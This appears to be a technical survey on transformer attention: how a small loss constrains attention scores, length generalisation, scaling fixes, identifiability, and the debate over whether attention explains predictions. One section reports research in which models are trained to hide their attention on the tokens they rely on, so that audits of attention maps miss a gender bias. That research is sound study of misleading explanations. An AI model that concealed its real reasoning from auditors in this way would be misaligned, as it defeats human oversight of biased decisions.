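The input consists of $a$ fixed tokens, the string, $b$ delimiters, the first of which is a line break, and the part of the string copied so far. Here $a$ is a number of tokens, as in the paper, and no longer an attention weight. Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer can copy every string of up to five bits if the position encoding depends only on the distance between tokens. They therefore arrange the text in a grid, where each line break starts a new row, and let the scores depend on the difference in rows and columns. For the theorem they set $b = a + 2$,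 which puts the bit to copy directly above the current token.

Three further assumptions apply here. All parameters lie between $-M$ and $M$. Only the tokens 0 and 1 have non-zero value vectors. Every binary string of up to $L$ bits has a probability of at least $Lp$, so each prediction has a weight of at least $p$ in the average loss.

The two-label formula applies here with $\Delta = 2M$ when the value vectors are as large as allowed and all the attention goes to 0s and 1s. The lowest conceivable loss is $\log(1 + e^{-2M})$. For each prediction, the score gap is the highest score among positions that hold the correct bit minus the highest score among all other positions. Wen and colleagues show that if this gap is at most $S$ in even one training prediction, for some $S > M$, then the average loss exceeds the floor by at least

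$$\frac{p}{e^{2M} + 1}\cdot\frac{M e^{-S}}{2L + a + b}.$$

If the excess loss is smaller than this, every gap in training must be larger than $S$.

The proof first converts the score gap into attention. The input has fewer than $2L + a + b$ tokens, so a position whose score is within $S$ of the highest gets at least $e^{-S}/(2L+a+b)$ of the attention. The correct bit loses this weight, which lowers its logit lead by at least $M$ times as much. The loss is convex in the lead, so the loss on that prediction rises by at least the slope at the floor, $1/(e^{2M}+1)$, times this reduction. The factor $p$ then accounts for the other predictions, which might all be at the floor. (A separate step covers value vectors that are clearly smaller than $M$, which raise the loss even more.)

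For example, take $M = 5$, strings of up to ten bits that are all equally likely, $a = 1$ and $b = 3$. An excess loss below $1.1 \times 10^{-12}$ forces every score gap above 6, so positions without the correct bit get at most about 5% of the attention. The floor is 0.000045, so the average loss would have to match it to about seven significant digits.

Wen and colleagues don't need to observe such a small excess loss, because they study the parameters with the lowest possible average loss for a given $M$. Scores come from multiplying queries by keys, so they can grow like $M^2$, while the value vectors grow only like $M$. In a $d$-dimensional model, the paper constructs parameters whose smallest score gap is close to $M^2 d/2$, which makes the excess loss shrink roughly like $e^{-M^2 d/2}$, apart from the factor the floor contributes. The best parameters must do at least as well. For large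 enough $M$, this outweighs $1/p$ and every other constant, so their smallest gap must be larger than

$$\frac{M^2 d}{2} - 3M^2\sqrt{d\log L}.$$

The final theorem extends this to strings much longer than those in training. If the frequencies in the position encoding are random, then with probability at least $1 - 3/d$ there is some $M_0$ such that, for every $M > M_0$, the best parameters copy every binary string of up to $L^{\sqrt d/2}$ bits.

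As in Wu and colleagues' model, the extension depends on the structure of the scores. A score depends only on the two tokens and their relative position, so the same score occurs in many strings. In a string full of 0s, the loss doesn't depend on which 0 the layer attends to. But training also includes strings with almost no 0s except the one to copy, and a large gap in those strings constrains the scores in all the other strings. Even so, for long strings the proof guarantees that the correct bit gets at least $e^{M^2}$ times as much attention as the wrong bit, wherever the correct bit appears.

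The theorem applies only to models with more than 96,000 dimensions and a maximum training length above $10^{19}$ bits, because its conditions include $L > d^4$ and $d > (\log L)^3$, with both $L$ and $d$ above 10,000. In the experiments, a one-layer model trained on strings of up to 100 bits copied strings 1,000 times longer without error, so the result seems to hold far outside the range the proof covers.

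Other proofs convert a loss into a score gap in much the same way. Wu and colleagues show that if the correct token has a weight of at least $1/(2K)$ on every example, the smallest score gap in training is at least

$$\log\frac{\kappa}{2KN L_{\max} E},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest context. Here $1/N$ plays the part of $p$, and $\kappa$ again carries the exponential dependence on the value scale.

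*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) follows the attention parameters during training and bounds how far they have moved when a loss reaches $\varepsilon/K$. The main term in the upper bound is

$$\log\frac{(K-1)(1-\sqrt\varepsilon)}{\sqrt\varepsilon},$$

which is the score gap at which $K - 1$ equally scored competitors together get a weight of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The lower bound has the same form with $\sqrt{2K\varepsilon/(K+1)}$ in place of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. For $K = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two terms are 4.39 and 4.06, so they are close together. However, this result covers only one course of training.

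These bounds are hard to apply to a language model because nobody knows the floor. Wen and colleagues also trained three language models with 730 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, and the training losses ended between 2.49 and 2.51. Much of that loss would remain even with perfect attention, since the next word in a text is often unpredictable. Even if we knew that the excess loss was only 0.001, the factor $N$ for 100 billion predictions would still allow an excess of 100 million on any one of them.

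## What small error requires of the attention scores as sequences grow

Softmax produces the attention weights from scores, so a limit on the distractor mass is also a requirement on the scores. Suppose one wanted position has a score $r$ higher than each of $n$ distractors. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the distractors' scores to 0. Their exponentials then add up to $n$, the wanted position contributes $e^r$, and the distractor mass is $n/(e^r + n)$. For this mass to equal $\delta$, the gap must be

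$$r = \log\frac{n(1-\delta)}{\delta} = \log n + \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

The first term depends only on the number of distractors, and the second only on how small their mass must be. For $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is 4.6.

| Distractors | Gap needed for a distractor mass of 1% | Distractor mass if the gap stays at 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 16.1 | 50% |
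| 1,000,000 | 18.4 | 91% |

If the wanted position's value vector equals the target and the separation is $g$, the basic bound limits the distractor mass to at most $\varepsilon/g$ for an output error of at most $\varepsilon$. With a separation of 1 and 1,000 tied distractors, an error of at most 0.01 therefore requires a score gap of at least 11.5.

*Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every wanted position scores at least $r$ above every distractor, the distractor mass is at most $ne^{-r}$, even when the distractors' scores differ. A gap of $\log(n/\delta)$ is therefore enough to keep that mass at or below $\delta$, and Horbatko uses the same condition. For 1,000 distractors and $\delta = 0.01$, this gap is 11.513, compared with 11.503 from the exact formula for ties. If only ten of the 1,000 distractors tie for the highest score and the rest score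 10 lower, a gap of 6.9 is enough. Having $k$ wanted positions with equal scores reduces the required gap by $\log k$, so the gap need not grow with the sequence if the wanted positions' share of it stays the same.

In the trigger task, an ordinary token should attend only to BOS, and each sequence has only one BOS. In the simple solution, where BOS scores $c$ higher than everything else, $c = 10$ was enough for a sequence of four. With the same $c$ and 100,000 ordinary tokens, BOS gets only 18% of the attention, and the third coordinate of the output is 0.82 when it should be zero. The constant in Súkeník and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on length, so a small loss requires the same sink in a long sequence as in a short one, and $c$ has to grow with the logarithm of the length to produce it.

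### Bounded scores and sensitivity to one symbol

Now suppose that the scores can't grow. If no two of them ever differ by more than $\Gamma$, the wanted position gets at most $e^\Gamma/(e^\Gamma + n)$ of the attention, and the basic bound gives

$$\|o - y\| \ge \frac{n}{n + e^\Gamma}\,g.$$

As $n$ grows, this lower limit on the error approaches $g$, as long as the separation itself doesn't shrink.

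Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, used an early form of this argument to prove that changing one input symbol of a transformer, other than the last, changes the final output by an amount that shrinks in inverse proportion to the input's length. With fixed parameters, all scores lie between some $-A$ and $A$, so in an input of $N$ symbols no attention weight exceeds $e^{2A}/(N-1)$. In the first layer, the changed symbol affects the other positions only through weights this small. In the next layer, each position averages many vectors that have changed by about $1/N$ and one that may have changed a lot but again has a tiny weight, so the result still changes by order $1/N$. Each further layer increases the constant but not the order.

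This limits accuracy when changing one symbol changes the target. Suppose two inputs differ in one symbol and their targets are a distance $\tau$ apart, while the outputs are at most $K/N$ apart. By the triangle inequality, the two errors add up to at least $\tau - K/N$, so at least one of them is $(\tau - K/N)/2$ or more. Hahn's main example is PARITY, the set of bit strings with an even number of 1s, where flipping any bit changes the answer. As the strings get longer, the model's cross-entropy approaches that of guessing.

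The proof assumes that the number of layers and the size of the parameters and position vectors don't grow with the input. It also assumes that the functions between attention layers are Lipschitz, which means they can magnify a change by at most a fixed factor. Hahn noted that a transformer can still solve PARITY up to any given length, so the result doesn't necessarily limit practical systems.

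Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, replied that a tiny difference in output can still have the right sign. They built a two-layer transformer that correctly classifies strings of every length by parity. When the input length $N$ is even, its output has size $2\tanh(c)/N^2$ for some constant $c$, and the sign gives the answer. For $c = 1$ and $N = 100$, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50004. Perfect accuracy with probabilities this close to 1/2 is consistent with Hahn's result, because that result concerns cross-entropy.

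Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, can turn this tiny output into a confident one at every length, but only without the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant, the operation is Lipschitz and Hahn's limit applies again. Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that recognises PARITY, but they couldn't get one to learn it by training.

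Their second task, FIRST, is closer to the question of attention weights. The model must report whether a string starts with a 1, so only one position matters. Transformers trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. Chiang and Cholak explain this with a single head that gives the first bit a score of $c$ and the other $N - 1$ positions a score of 0. Each bit then votes for its own value with its attention weight. If all the others disagree with the first bit, it wins only if

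$$c > \log(N-1),$$

which is the gap formula with $\delta = 1/2$. Training on short strings only requires a $c$ large enough for short strings.

### Dispersion in trained models

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that every attention weight in a transformer must fall towards zero as the input grows. Their theorem assumes input vectors from a finite set, continuous layers, a fixed positive softmax temperature (the number that divides the scores) and heads that can attend to the whole input.

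A finite set of vectors is bounded, and continuous feedforward layers keep it bounded. Attention layers output weighted averages, which stay in the convex hull of the value vectors. The queries and keys therefore stay within fixed limits at any input length, and so do the scores. Rotary embeddings don't change this, because they rotate queries and keys without lengthening them. The theorem applies to BOS too, so a model that meets these assumptions can't maintain a sink on one token at every length.

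The length at which this matters grows exponentially with the spread, the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in the small language models Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average in Gemma 2B was 5.69, and a head with that spread can give no token more than 6.9% of its attention at this length. The largest spread was 14.78 in Gemma 2B and 32.74 in Gemma 7B. With a spread of 14.78, one token among 2.6 million could still get half the attention, and with 32.74, one among more than 100 trillion could. The theorem therefore matters for some heads at ordinary lengths and is practically irrelevant to others. Other inputs might produce larger spreads in the same heads.

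In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained a single attention head to find the highest-priority item in a set and output which of ten classes it belongs to. Each set used in training had 5 to 16 items.

| Items in the test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Both the number of competitors and the gap between the two highest priorities change between the rows. The priorities are random numbers between 0 and 1, so the average gap is about 0.06 with 16 items and 0.00006 with 16,384. With more items, the head has to distinguish closer priorities as well as outweigh more competitors, and the accuracy figures combine the two difficulties.

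### Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the length

Chiang and Cholak's remedy was to multiply every attention score by the logarithm of the input length. If the gap before scaling is $r$, the wanted position's exponential becomes $n^r$ (ignoring the difference between $n$ and $n+1$), and the distractor mass becomes

$$\frac{n}{n^r + n} = \frac{1}{1 + n^{r-1}}.$$

| Gap before scaling | Distractor mass, $n = 1{,}000$ | Distractor mass, $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
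|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 20% | 5.9% |
| 1.5 | 3.1% | 0.1% |

A fixed gap above 1 now makes attention more concentrated as the sequence grows, while a gap below 1 still lets it spread. With this change, models trained on FIRST reached perfect accuracy on strings of length 1,000 for every training length tested, including 10. The gain was smaller in English-to-Vietnamese translation. When the training sentences had at most 20 tokens and the test sentences were longer, scaling raised the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. Scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths.

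In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified model and found a sharp transition when attention scores are scaled by $\log n$. All the token vectors collapse to a single direction with less scaling, and each token attends only to itself with more. They use this result to justify the logarithmic scaling in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, and in the Qwen language models.

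But the logarithm comes from assuming that the distractors stay a fixed distance below the wanted position. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), the tokens are random, so a longer context contains tokens ever closer to the query's direction. If the scores are multiplied by $\beta$, the tokens that get substantial weight lie within a distance of about $\beta^{-1/2}$ of the query. In $d$ dimensions, their expected number is proportional to $n\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$. Keeping this number constant requires a $\beta$ proportional to

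$$n^{2/(d-1)}.$$

In three dimensions the factor is $n$, far more than $\log n$. In 64 dimensions, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens raises the factor by only 25%, while $\log n$ doubles.

One of Horbatko's constructions shows how much near ties can matter. A head finds a token a set number of positions back by scoring every position with the cosine of its distance, in radians, from the wanted one. The wanted position scores 1, and any position whose distance is close to a multiple of $2\pi$ scores almost as high. With 20 positions, the closest competitor is 19 positions away and scores 0.011 lower. With 100 positions, one 44 away scores only 0.00016 lower. To guarantee the wanted position 99% of the attention by the sufficient condition above, the multiplier must rise from about 670 to about 59,000, although the logarithm in the condition rises only from 7.5 to 9.2.

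Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, unify these cases by proving that the number of competitors within each distance of the highest score determines the critical factor. Earlier analyses found factors from $(\log n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$ because they assumed different distributions of scores. So no single function of length is right for every head. *AdaRoPE* (2026) similarly argues that heads within one model need different scaling, and gives each head its own. For instance, a head that should average many tokens doesn't need a factor that magnifies small differences between their scores.

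Tests on long texts show clear but uneven gains from scaling. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) tests HypeNet, a model that combines softmax attention with a cheaper linear form, on finding a fact hidden in a long text. Without scaling, the model had limited success beyond its training length. A constant factor of 1.5 helped, and a factor that grows with the logarithm of the position helped most. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that, in a full-attention model at 16,000 tokens, logarithmic scaling raised accuracy from 99% to 100% at finding a single item, from 92% to 98% when the text contained several keys, and from 17% to 19% at tracking the values of variables. Most of the errors on the last task must have a cause other than the missing factor.

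Veličković and colleagues tried a factor that depends on the attention weights instead of the length. Their method lowers the temperature when the weights are spread out, without retraining the model. On sets of 1,024 items it raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7%, and on sets of 16,384 from 12.4% to 14.0%. Lowering the temperature can't help much when the wrong item already has the highest score, and it can make the result worse.

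### Changing the rule that produces the weights

With sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from the scores and can give weights of exactly zero, the required gap doesn't grow with length. If the wanted position scores at least 1 above all the others, the threshold is exactly 1 below its score, and every distractor gets a weight of zero. For a gap $r$ between 0 and 1 and $n$ tied distractors, solving for the threshold gives a distractor mass of

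$$\frac{n}{n+1}(1-r).$$

Limiting the distractors' total weight to 1% therefore requires a gap of about 0.99, whether there are 1,000 distractors or a million. Bounded scores no longer force attention to spread, although near ties still do. The drawback is that a position with zero weight gets no gradient through its score during training, so small changes to that score don't reveal whether attending to the position would help. Veličković and colleagues list sparse attention among the possible ways around their theorem, but note that hard attention, which selects only the highest score, has tended to work poorly in large-scale training.

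Another approach is to reduce the number of distractors. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* describes HiLS, an architecture that selects chunks of the text and gives zero weight to everything outside those chunks and a local window. If a layer narrows 100,000 tied distractors down to 1,000 before applying softmax, the score gap needed to keep their combined weight at 1% falls from 16.1 to 11.5. The layer must still select the right chunk, which becomes harder as the number of chunks grows.

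Horbatko's architecture, Sessa, keeps softmax but feeds a layer's earlier outputs back into its later ones, so a token can influence a position through many intermediate steps. Even when the feedback weights are uniform, an early token's influence at position $t$ can fall as $t^{-\beta}$, for a chosen $\beta$ between 0 and 1, instead of $1/t$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a position 100 times further along receives a tenth of the influence instead of a hundredth. In matched experiments, Sessa did better on long-context benchmarks than a standard transformer and Mamba, a recurrent alternative to attention.

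## Cases where a small loss leaves the attention weights free

The score requirements above follow from a limit on the distractor mass, which holds only under certain conditions on the value vectors. If the value vectors don't meet those conditions, or if later parts of the network correct the layer's output, the loss can be small with very different attention weights. This happens in both trained models and constructed examples.

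### Three small constructions

In each row below, the layer hits its target exactly while giving the wanted position no attention. (Softmax weights can't be exactly zero, but they can come as close as the permitted error requires.)

| Construction | Target | Value vector of the wanted position | Other value vectors | Weights, wanted position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
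| Equal value | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0, 1 |
| Zero value | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 1 |

The first row violates the basic bound's requirement of a positive separation because the distractors average to the target, even though each is 1 away from it. In the second row, the other token's value vector equals the target, so that token counts as a matching position even if its content is irrelevant. The same happens in the third row, where the target is zero and the value matrix maps the other token to zero.

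Cancellation is hard to maintain, because the scores of the two distractors must agree to within 0.02 on every input to keep the error in the first row below 0.01. Attending to the wanted position is easier, because its score can exceed the others by any amount above some minimum.

Positions often have equal values, for example when a word occurs twice and the layer ignores position. The basic bound then constrains which value the layer reads, but not how the layer divides attention weight among the positions that share that value.

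The trigger task rules out zero values, but the task of a given head in a language model may not.

### Sequences longer than the head dimension

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They prove that the weights are usually not identifiable in long sequences. With $n$ visible positions and value vectors of dimension $d_h$, a head's weights can change in at least $n - d_h - 1$ independent directions without changing the head's output or the sum of the weights. BERT has $d_h = 64$, so with 128 tokens there are at least 63 such directions.

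The new weights must also be non-negative. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive, and infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. How far the weights can move depends on where they start, because a weight that is already tiny soon reaches zero in any direction that lowers it.

Suppose three positions have the one-dimensional values 0, 1 and 2. If the target is 1, the weights $(t, 1-2t, t)$ give exactly the right output for every $t$ from 0 to 0.5, so the middle position can get anywhere from none to all of the attention. If the target is 2, only the weights $(0,0,1)$ give exactly the right output. Every weighted average of the other two values is at least 1 away from this target, so by the basic bound, an error of 0.01 allows at most 1% of the attention on the other two positions.

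Brunner and colleagues note this kind of exception. When one position has all the attention, another solution exists only if some free direction lowers only that position's weight. Such a direction exists exactly when the position's value vector is a weighted average of the others, that is, when the separation is zero. Long sequences therefore leave individual weights undetermined, but not necessarily the total weight on the distractors.

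Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which removes the part of the attention weights that doesn't affect the output. On Wikipedia text, its correlation with BERT's raw attention fell as sequences grew beyond 64 tokens. The raw weights peak on the separator token in the middle layers, but the effective weights don't.

We would expect that of a no-op, but the weight on the separator still matters. In the three-token example at the start, BOS has a value vector of zero, so its effective attention is always zero. Yet lowering its real weight must raise another token's weight, which changes the output. Effective attention loses this information because its weights need not sum to 1 and can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant, "efficient" attention, that remains a probability distribution.

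*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) also points out that Brunner and colleagues analyse only the averaging step and leave out the queries and keys, which produce the weights. The queries and keys may be unable to produce a given set of weights even if those weights give the right output, so the size of the key vectors matters too.

### Balanced brackets

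*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies models that predict the next bracket in a string with several types of bracket. The strings belong to a Dyck language, in which every closing bracket must have the same type as the last unmatched opening bracket, so "([])" is allowed and "([)]" is not. Predicting which closing bracket may come next requires the type of that opening bracket, so we might expect the model to attend to it.

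A small training loss does not have to constrain the attention weights. The paper proves that a two-layer transformer whose attention weights are all equal can generate Dyck strings (balanced brackets) of any length. For the prefix "([]" with a start token in front, uniform attention gives each of the four tokens a weight of 1/4. If the value vectors of "[" and "]" cancel, the attention output is a quarter of the sum of the value vectors of the start token and "(". Layer normalisation removes the factor of 1/4, and the feedforward network can then determine that ")" is the closing bracket allowed next.

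This is the cancellation construction in a working model. The attention layer has no fixed target here because the loss applies only after the feedforward network. The prediction is correct even though half of the attention goes to a matched pair that does not affect which bracket comes next.

The loss does constrain the model in another way. Wen, Liu and colleagues assume that the first layer's output depends only on each bracket's type and depth, and that no value vector vanishes after normalisation subtracts its mean. If the model is optimal at every length, every matched pair must cancel. Otherwise, inserting enough copies of one pair would swamp the rest of the sum, and the model could no longer tell which bracket was still open. For a query at a closing bracket, let $s_{\text{open}}$ and $s_{\text{close}}$ be the scores of an earlier matched pair and let $v_{\text{open}}$ and $v_{\text{close}}$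 be its value vectors after the mean is subtracted. Then

$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}v_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}v_{\text{close}} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\alpha_{\text{open}}}{\alpha_{\text{close}}} = \frac{\|v_{\text{close}}\|}{\|v_{\text{open}}\|}.$$

Given the value vectors, the loss therefore determines the ratio of the two attention weights but not their sum.

A second theorem covers models that are only nearly optimal, assuming the feedforward part magnifies changes by at most a fixed factor. For training sequences of length $N$, inserting a matched pair changes the unnormalized attention sum by at most $C/N$ times the size of that sum for a certain short prefix. As in the trigger task, the quantity shown to be small combines attention with value vectors.

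The loss must be extremely small for this. With $k$ bracket types and a probability $q$ of opening a new bracket, it must be below

$$\left(\frac{q(1-q)}{k^2}\right)^N \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$. No allowed sequence is rarer than the factor in front of $\epsilon$, so the condition makes the loss small even on the rarest sequence. The experiments used $k = 2$, $q = 0.5$ and a maximum depth of 4. The theorem requires $N$ to be more than eight times the depth, and at $N = 33$ the factor is about $2 \times 10^{-40}$.

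In those experiments, two-layer models with one head per layer all reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training. Wen, Liu and colleagues compared the attention patterns of 40 training runs on one string of 16 brackets. The average squared difference between the patterns of two runs was 2.20 with position embeddings and 2.27 without, while random patterns differed by 2.85. So standard training doesn't produce the same attention pattern each time for this task.

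However, a model with 97% accuracy has a much larger loss than the theorem assumes. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, the models did much worse, and those whose matched pairs cancelled less well tended to do worst. The variation between runs also fell to 0.24 when the researchers replaced the first layer with a fixed code for each bracket's type and depth. So much of the freedom in the second layer's attention seems to come from the first layer's output.

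### Replacing the weights of trained classifiers

A well-known dispute about whether attention explains predictions began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which mainly studied BiLSTMs rather than transformers. BiLSTMs are recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction.

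Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights in trained networks. In one experiment, they shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the prediction. Many predictions hardly changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. For one negative film review, the median change was 0.006.

In the other experiment, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum.

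Detecting diabetes in hospital records was one clear exception, because changing the weights did change the output when the model predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are strong evidence, so moving attention away from them removes that evidence. The basic bound describes this situation, in which most of the other positions are well separated from the target.

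Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. They also point out that a yes-or-no prediction leaves the weights much freedom. The prediction depends on a single number, and the average film review in the data has 179 tokens, with one weight for each. Fixing that number and the sum of the weights still leaves 177 directions in which the weights can move.

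They therefore trained complete adversarial models to match the original predictions while producing different attention weights. They also trained models with uniform attention to see whether attention mattered at all. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Adversary | Divergence from learned attention |
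|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.646 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.576 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.615 |

On the long film reviews, the adversary did as well as the original model with almost entirely different attention, so the objection about separate searches doesn't hold there. On the diabetes task, the adversary was less accurate than the original, and uniform attention was also much worse. A weaker adversary matched the original score on that task, but its attention diverged from the original's by only 0.409. Even without an adversary, attention on the records without diabetes varied considerably between models trained from different random seeds.

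Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On the long reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the adversary's. The adversary's weights had worked in the BiLSTM, where each word's vector also carries information from other words. They also scored lower than the original weights in the simpler network on the diabetes task and the short reviews, but not on the anaemia task.

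Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar these vectors are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine similarity between each vector and their mean. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across 12 datasets. If the vectors are nearly the same, so are their weighted averages, and the separation is close to zero. Penalizing conicity during training lowered it from 0.69 to 0.08 on the long film reviews, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights then affected the predictions much more.

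Later attempts to find adversarial weights had mixed results. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that such weights are harder to find when training also encourages each vector to preserve the identity of its word. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried Wiegreffe and Pinter's method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method didn't produce different attention weights. Failing to find an adversary doesn't prove that none exists, but these results suggest that the weights aren't as free on every task as they are on yes-or-no tasks.

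### Keeping attention off the tokens that matter

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to avoid attending to tokens they needed. If $m$ is the attention mass on the forbidden tokens, the training loss includes the extra term

$$-\lambda\log(1-m),$$

which is zero when $m = 0$ and grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1. In one task, the model had to label biographies as male or female, with labels based only on the pronouns in the text. The penalty applied to attention on those pronouns.

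| Model | Accuracy without pronouns in the text | Normal training: accuracy, mass on pronouns | With the penalty ($\lambda = 1$): accuracy, mass on pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 66.8% | 100%, 99.2% | 99.2%, 0.8% |
| BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, below 0.000001% |
| BERT, average over heads | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, below 0.001% |

The models still used the pronouns, since none came close to this accuracy without them. To find out how, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero after training. The BiLSTM still labelled over 99% of biographies correctly, because its recurrent connections had already passed the information to neighbouring words. The embedding model, which has no such connections, fell to about 50%.

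During training, the pronouns' vectors had become much longer, which compensated for their small attention weights. A weight of 0.8% contributes as much as one of 99.2% if its value vector is 124 times as long. The basic bound allows this, because a mixture of a few long value vectors and many close to zero can still reach the target.

In copying and reversing sequences, each output token depends on one known input token, but a model can put almost no attention on that token and still predict most outputs correctly. Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to that token in a model with a recurrent encoder. In the reversal task, the attention mass on it fell from 94.1% to 0.01%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.8%. In the copying task, the mass fell from 98.8% to 0.02% and accuracy from 99.9% to 92.9%. Depending on the random seed, models attended one or two positions away from the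 right token or only to the first position.

A small loss can also leave the attention weights free in a transformer with several layers. Suppose the first layer copies the content of token 5 into the vector at position 6. The second layer can then get that content by attending to position 6 instead of position 5. The basic bound still applies to the second layer, but it classifies positions by their value vectors in that layer, so position 6 counts as a match even if the original word there is irrelevant. To draw conclusions about the original words, we would also need to know what content the earlier layers had moved between positions.

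In BERT, Brunner and colleagues found that each position's own word contributes less and less to its vector in deeper layers, though it usually remains the largest single contributor. Jain and Wallace's results are consistent with this. On the long film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance was 0.37 for BiLSTMs and about 0.65 for models that encode each word separately.

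Pruthi and colleagues trained models to hide their attention, which ordinary training does not do, so the experiments show that such hiding is possible but not that it is common. The results matter most when someone uses attention to audit a model. Three people looked at attention maps from a model that relied on gender to tell surgeons from physicians. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of its predictions when they saw the normal maps and none when they saw the manipulated ones.

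Recent work on the dispute therefore favours interventions over inspecting attention maps. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which removing the heads with the highest average weights did not always have the largest effect. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends such tests to language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. It first checks that an intervention has moved 16–24% of the attention mass, then tests whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Even a large intervention can have little effect if the positions that lose attention and those that gain it have similar average value vectors.

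### A token that attends to itself

A token can also avoid the sink by attending to itself, if the rest of the block cancels the attention output. Suppose the token $(0,1)$ should leave the block unchanged. If it gives itself all of the attention and $V$ is the identity, the attention layer adds $(0,1)$ and the residual stream becomes $(0,2)$. The feedforward network can then subtract $(0,1)$, so the block is an exact no-op even though its attention layer isn't. The sink proofs exclude this case because they set a target for the attention layer's output rather than the block's.

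The update may also be useful, in which case nothing needs to undo it. Súkeník and colleagues compare self-attention with a sink on a task where a dormant token $x$ must become $2x$. Here "dormant" means that the token needs no information from other tokens, even if its output isn't zero. The attention layer can add the second $x$ through self-attention, or it can use a sink to add nothing and leave the feedforward network to add the second $x$. In both cases, a copy-paste token must add the vector of the token just before it. Both solutions have zero loss, so the training objective can differ between them only through the penalty on squared parameters.

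The simplest comparison uses $T + 1$ orthogonal tokens and requires a score gap proportional to $\kappa$. The penalty on the query and key matrices depends on the sum of the singular values of their product. A sink needs only one direction because every token gives BOS a high score, so the sum is $\kappa\sqrt{T+1}$. Self-attention needs a separate direction for each token, so the sum is $\kappa(T+1)$. With 100 tokens, the sums are $10\kappa$ for a sink and $100\kappa$ for self-attention.

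This leaves out the extra work for the feedforward network, which Theorem 7.1 includes. It gives an upper limit on the total cost of the cheapest sink solution and a lower limit on the cost of any self-attention solution. With one kind of dormant token and one kind of copy-paste token, the limits are

$$\text{sink} \le \frac{2\kappa}{\sqrt d}\left(\frac{2r}{\gamma} + \sqrt2\Big(1+\frac1\gamma\Big)\right) + 30r + 57,$$

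$$\text{self-attention} \ge 2\sqrt{\tfrac23}\;\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{r(T-1)(T-2)}{dB}}.$$

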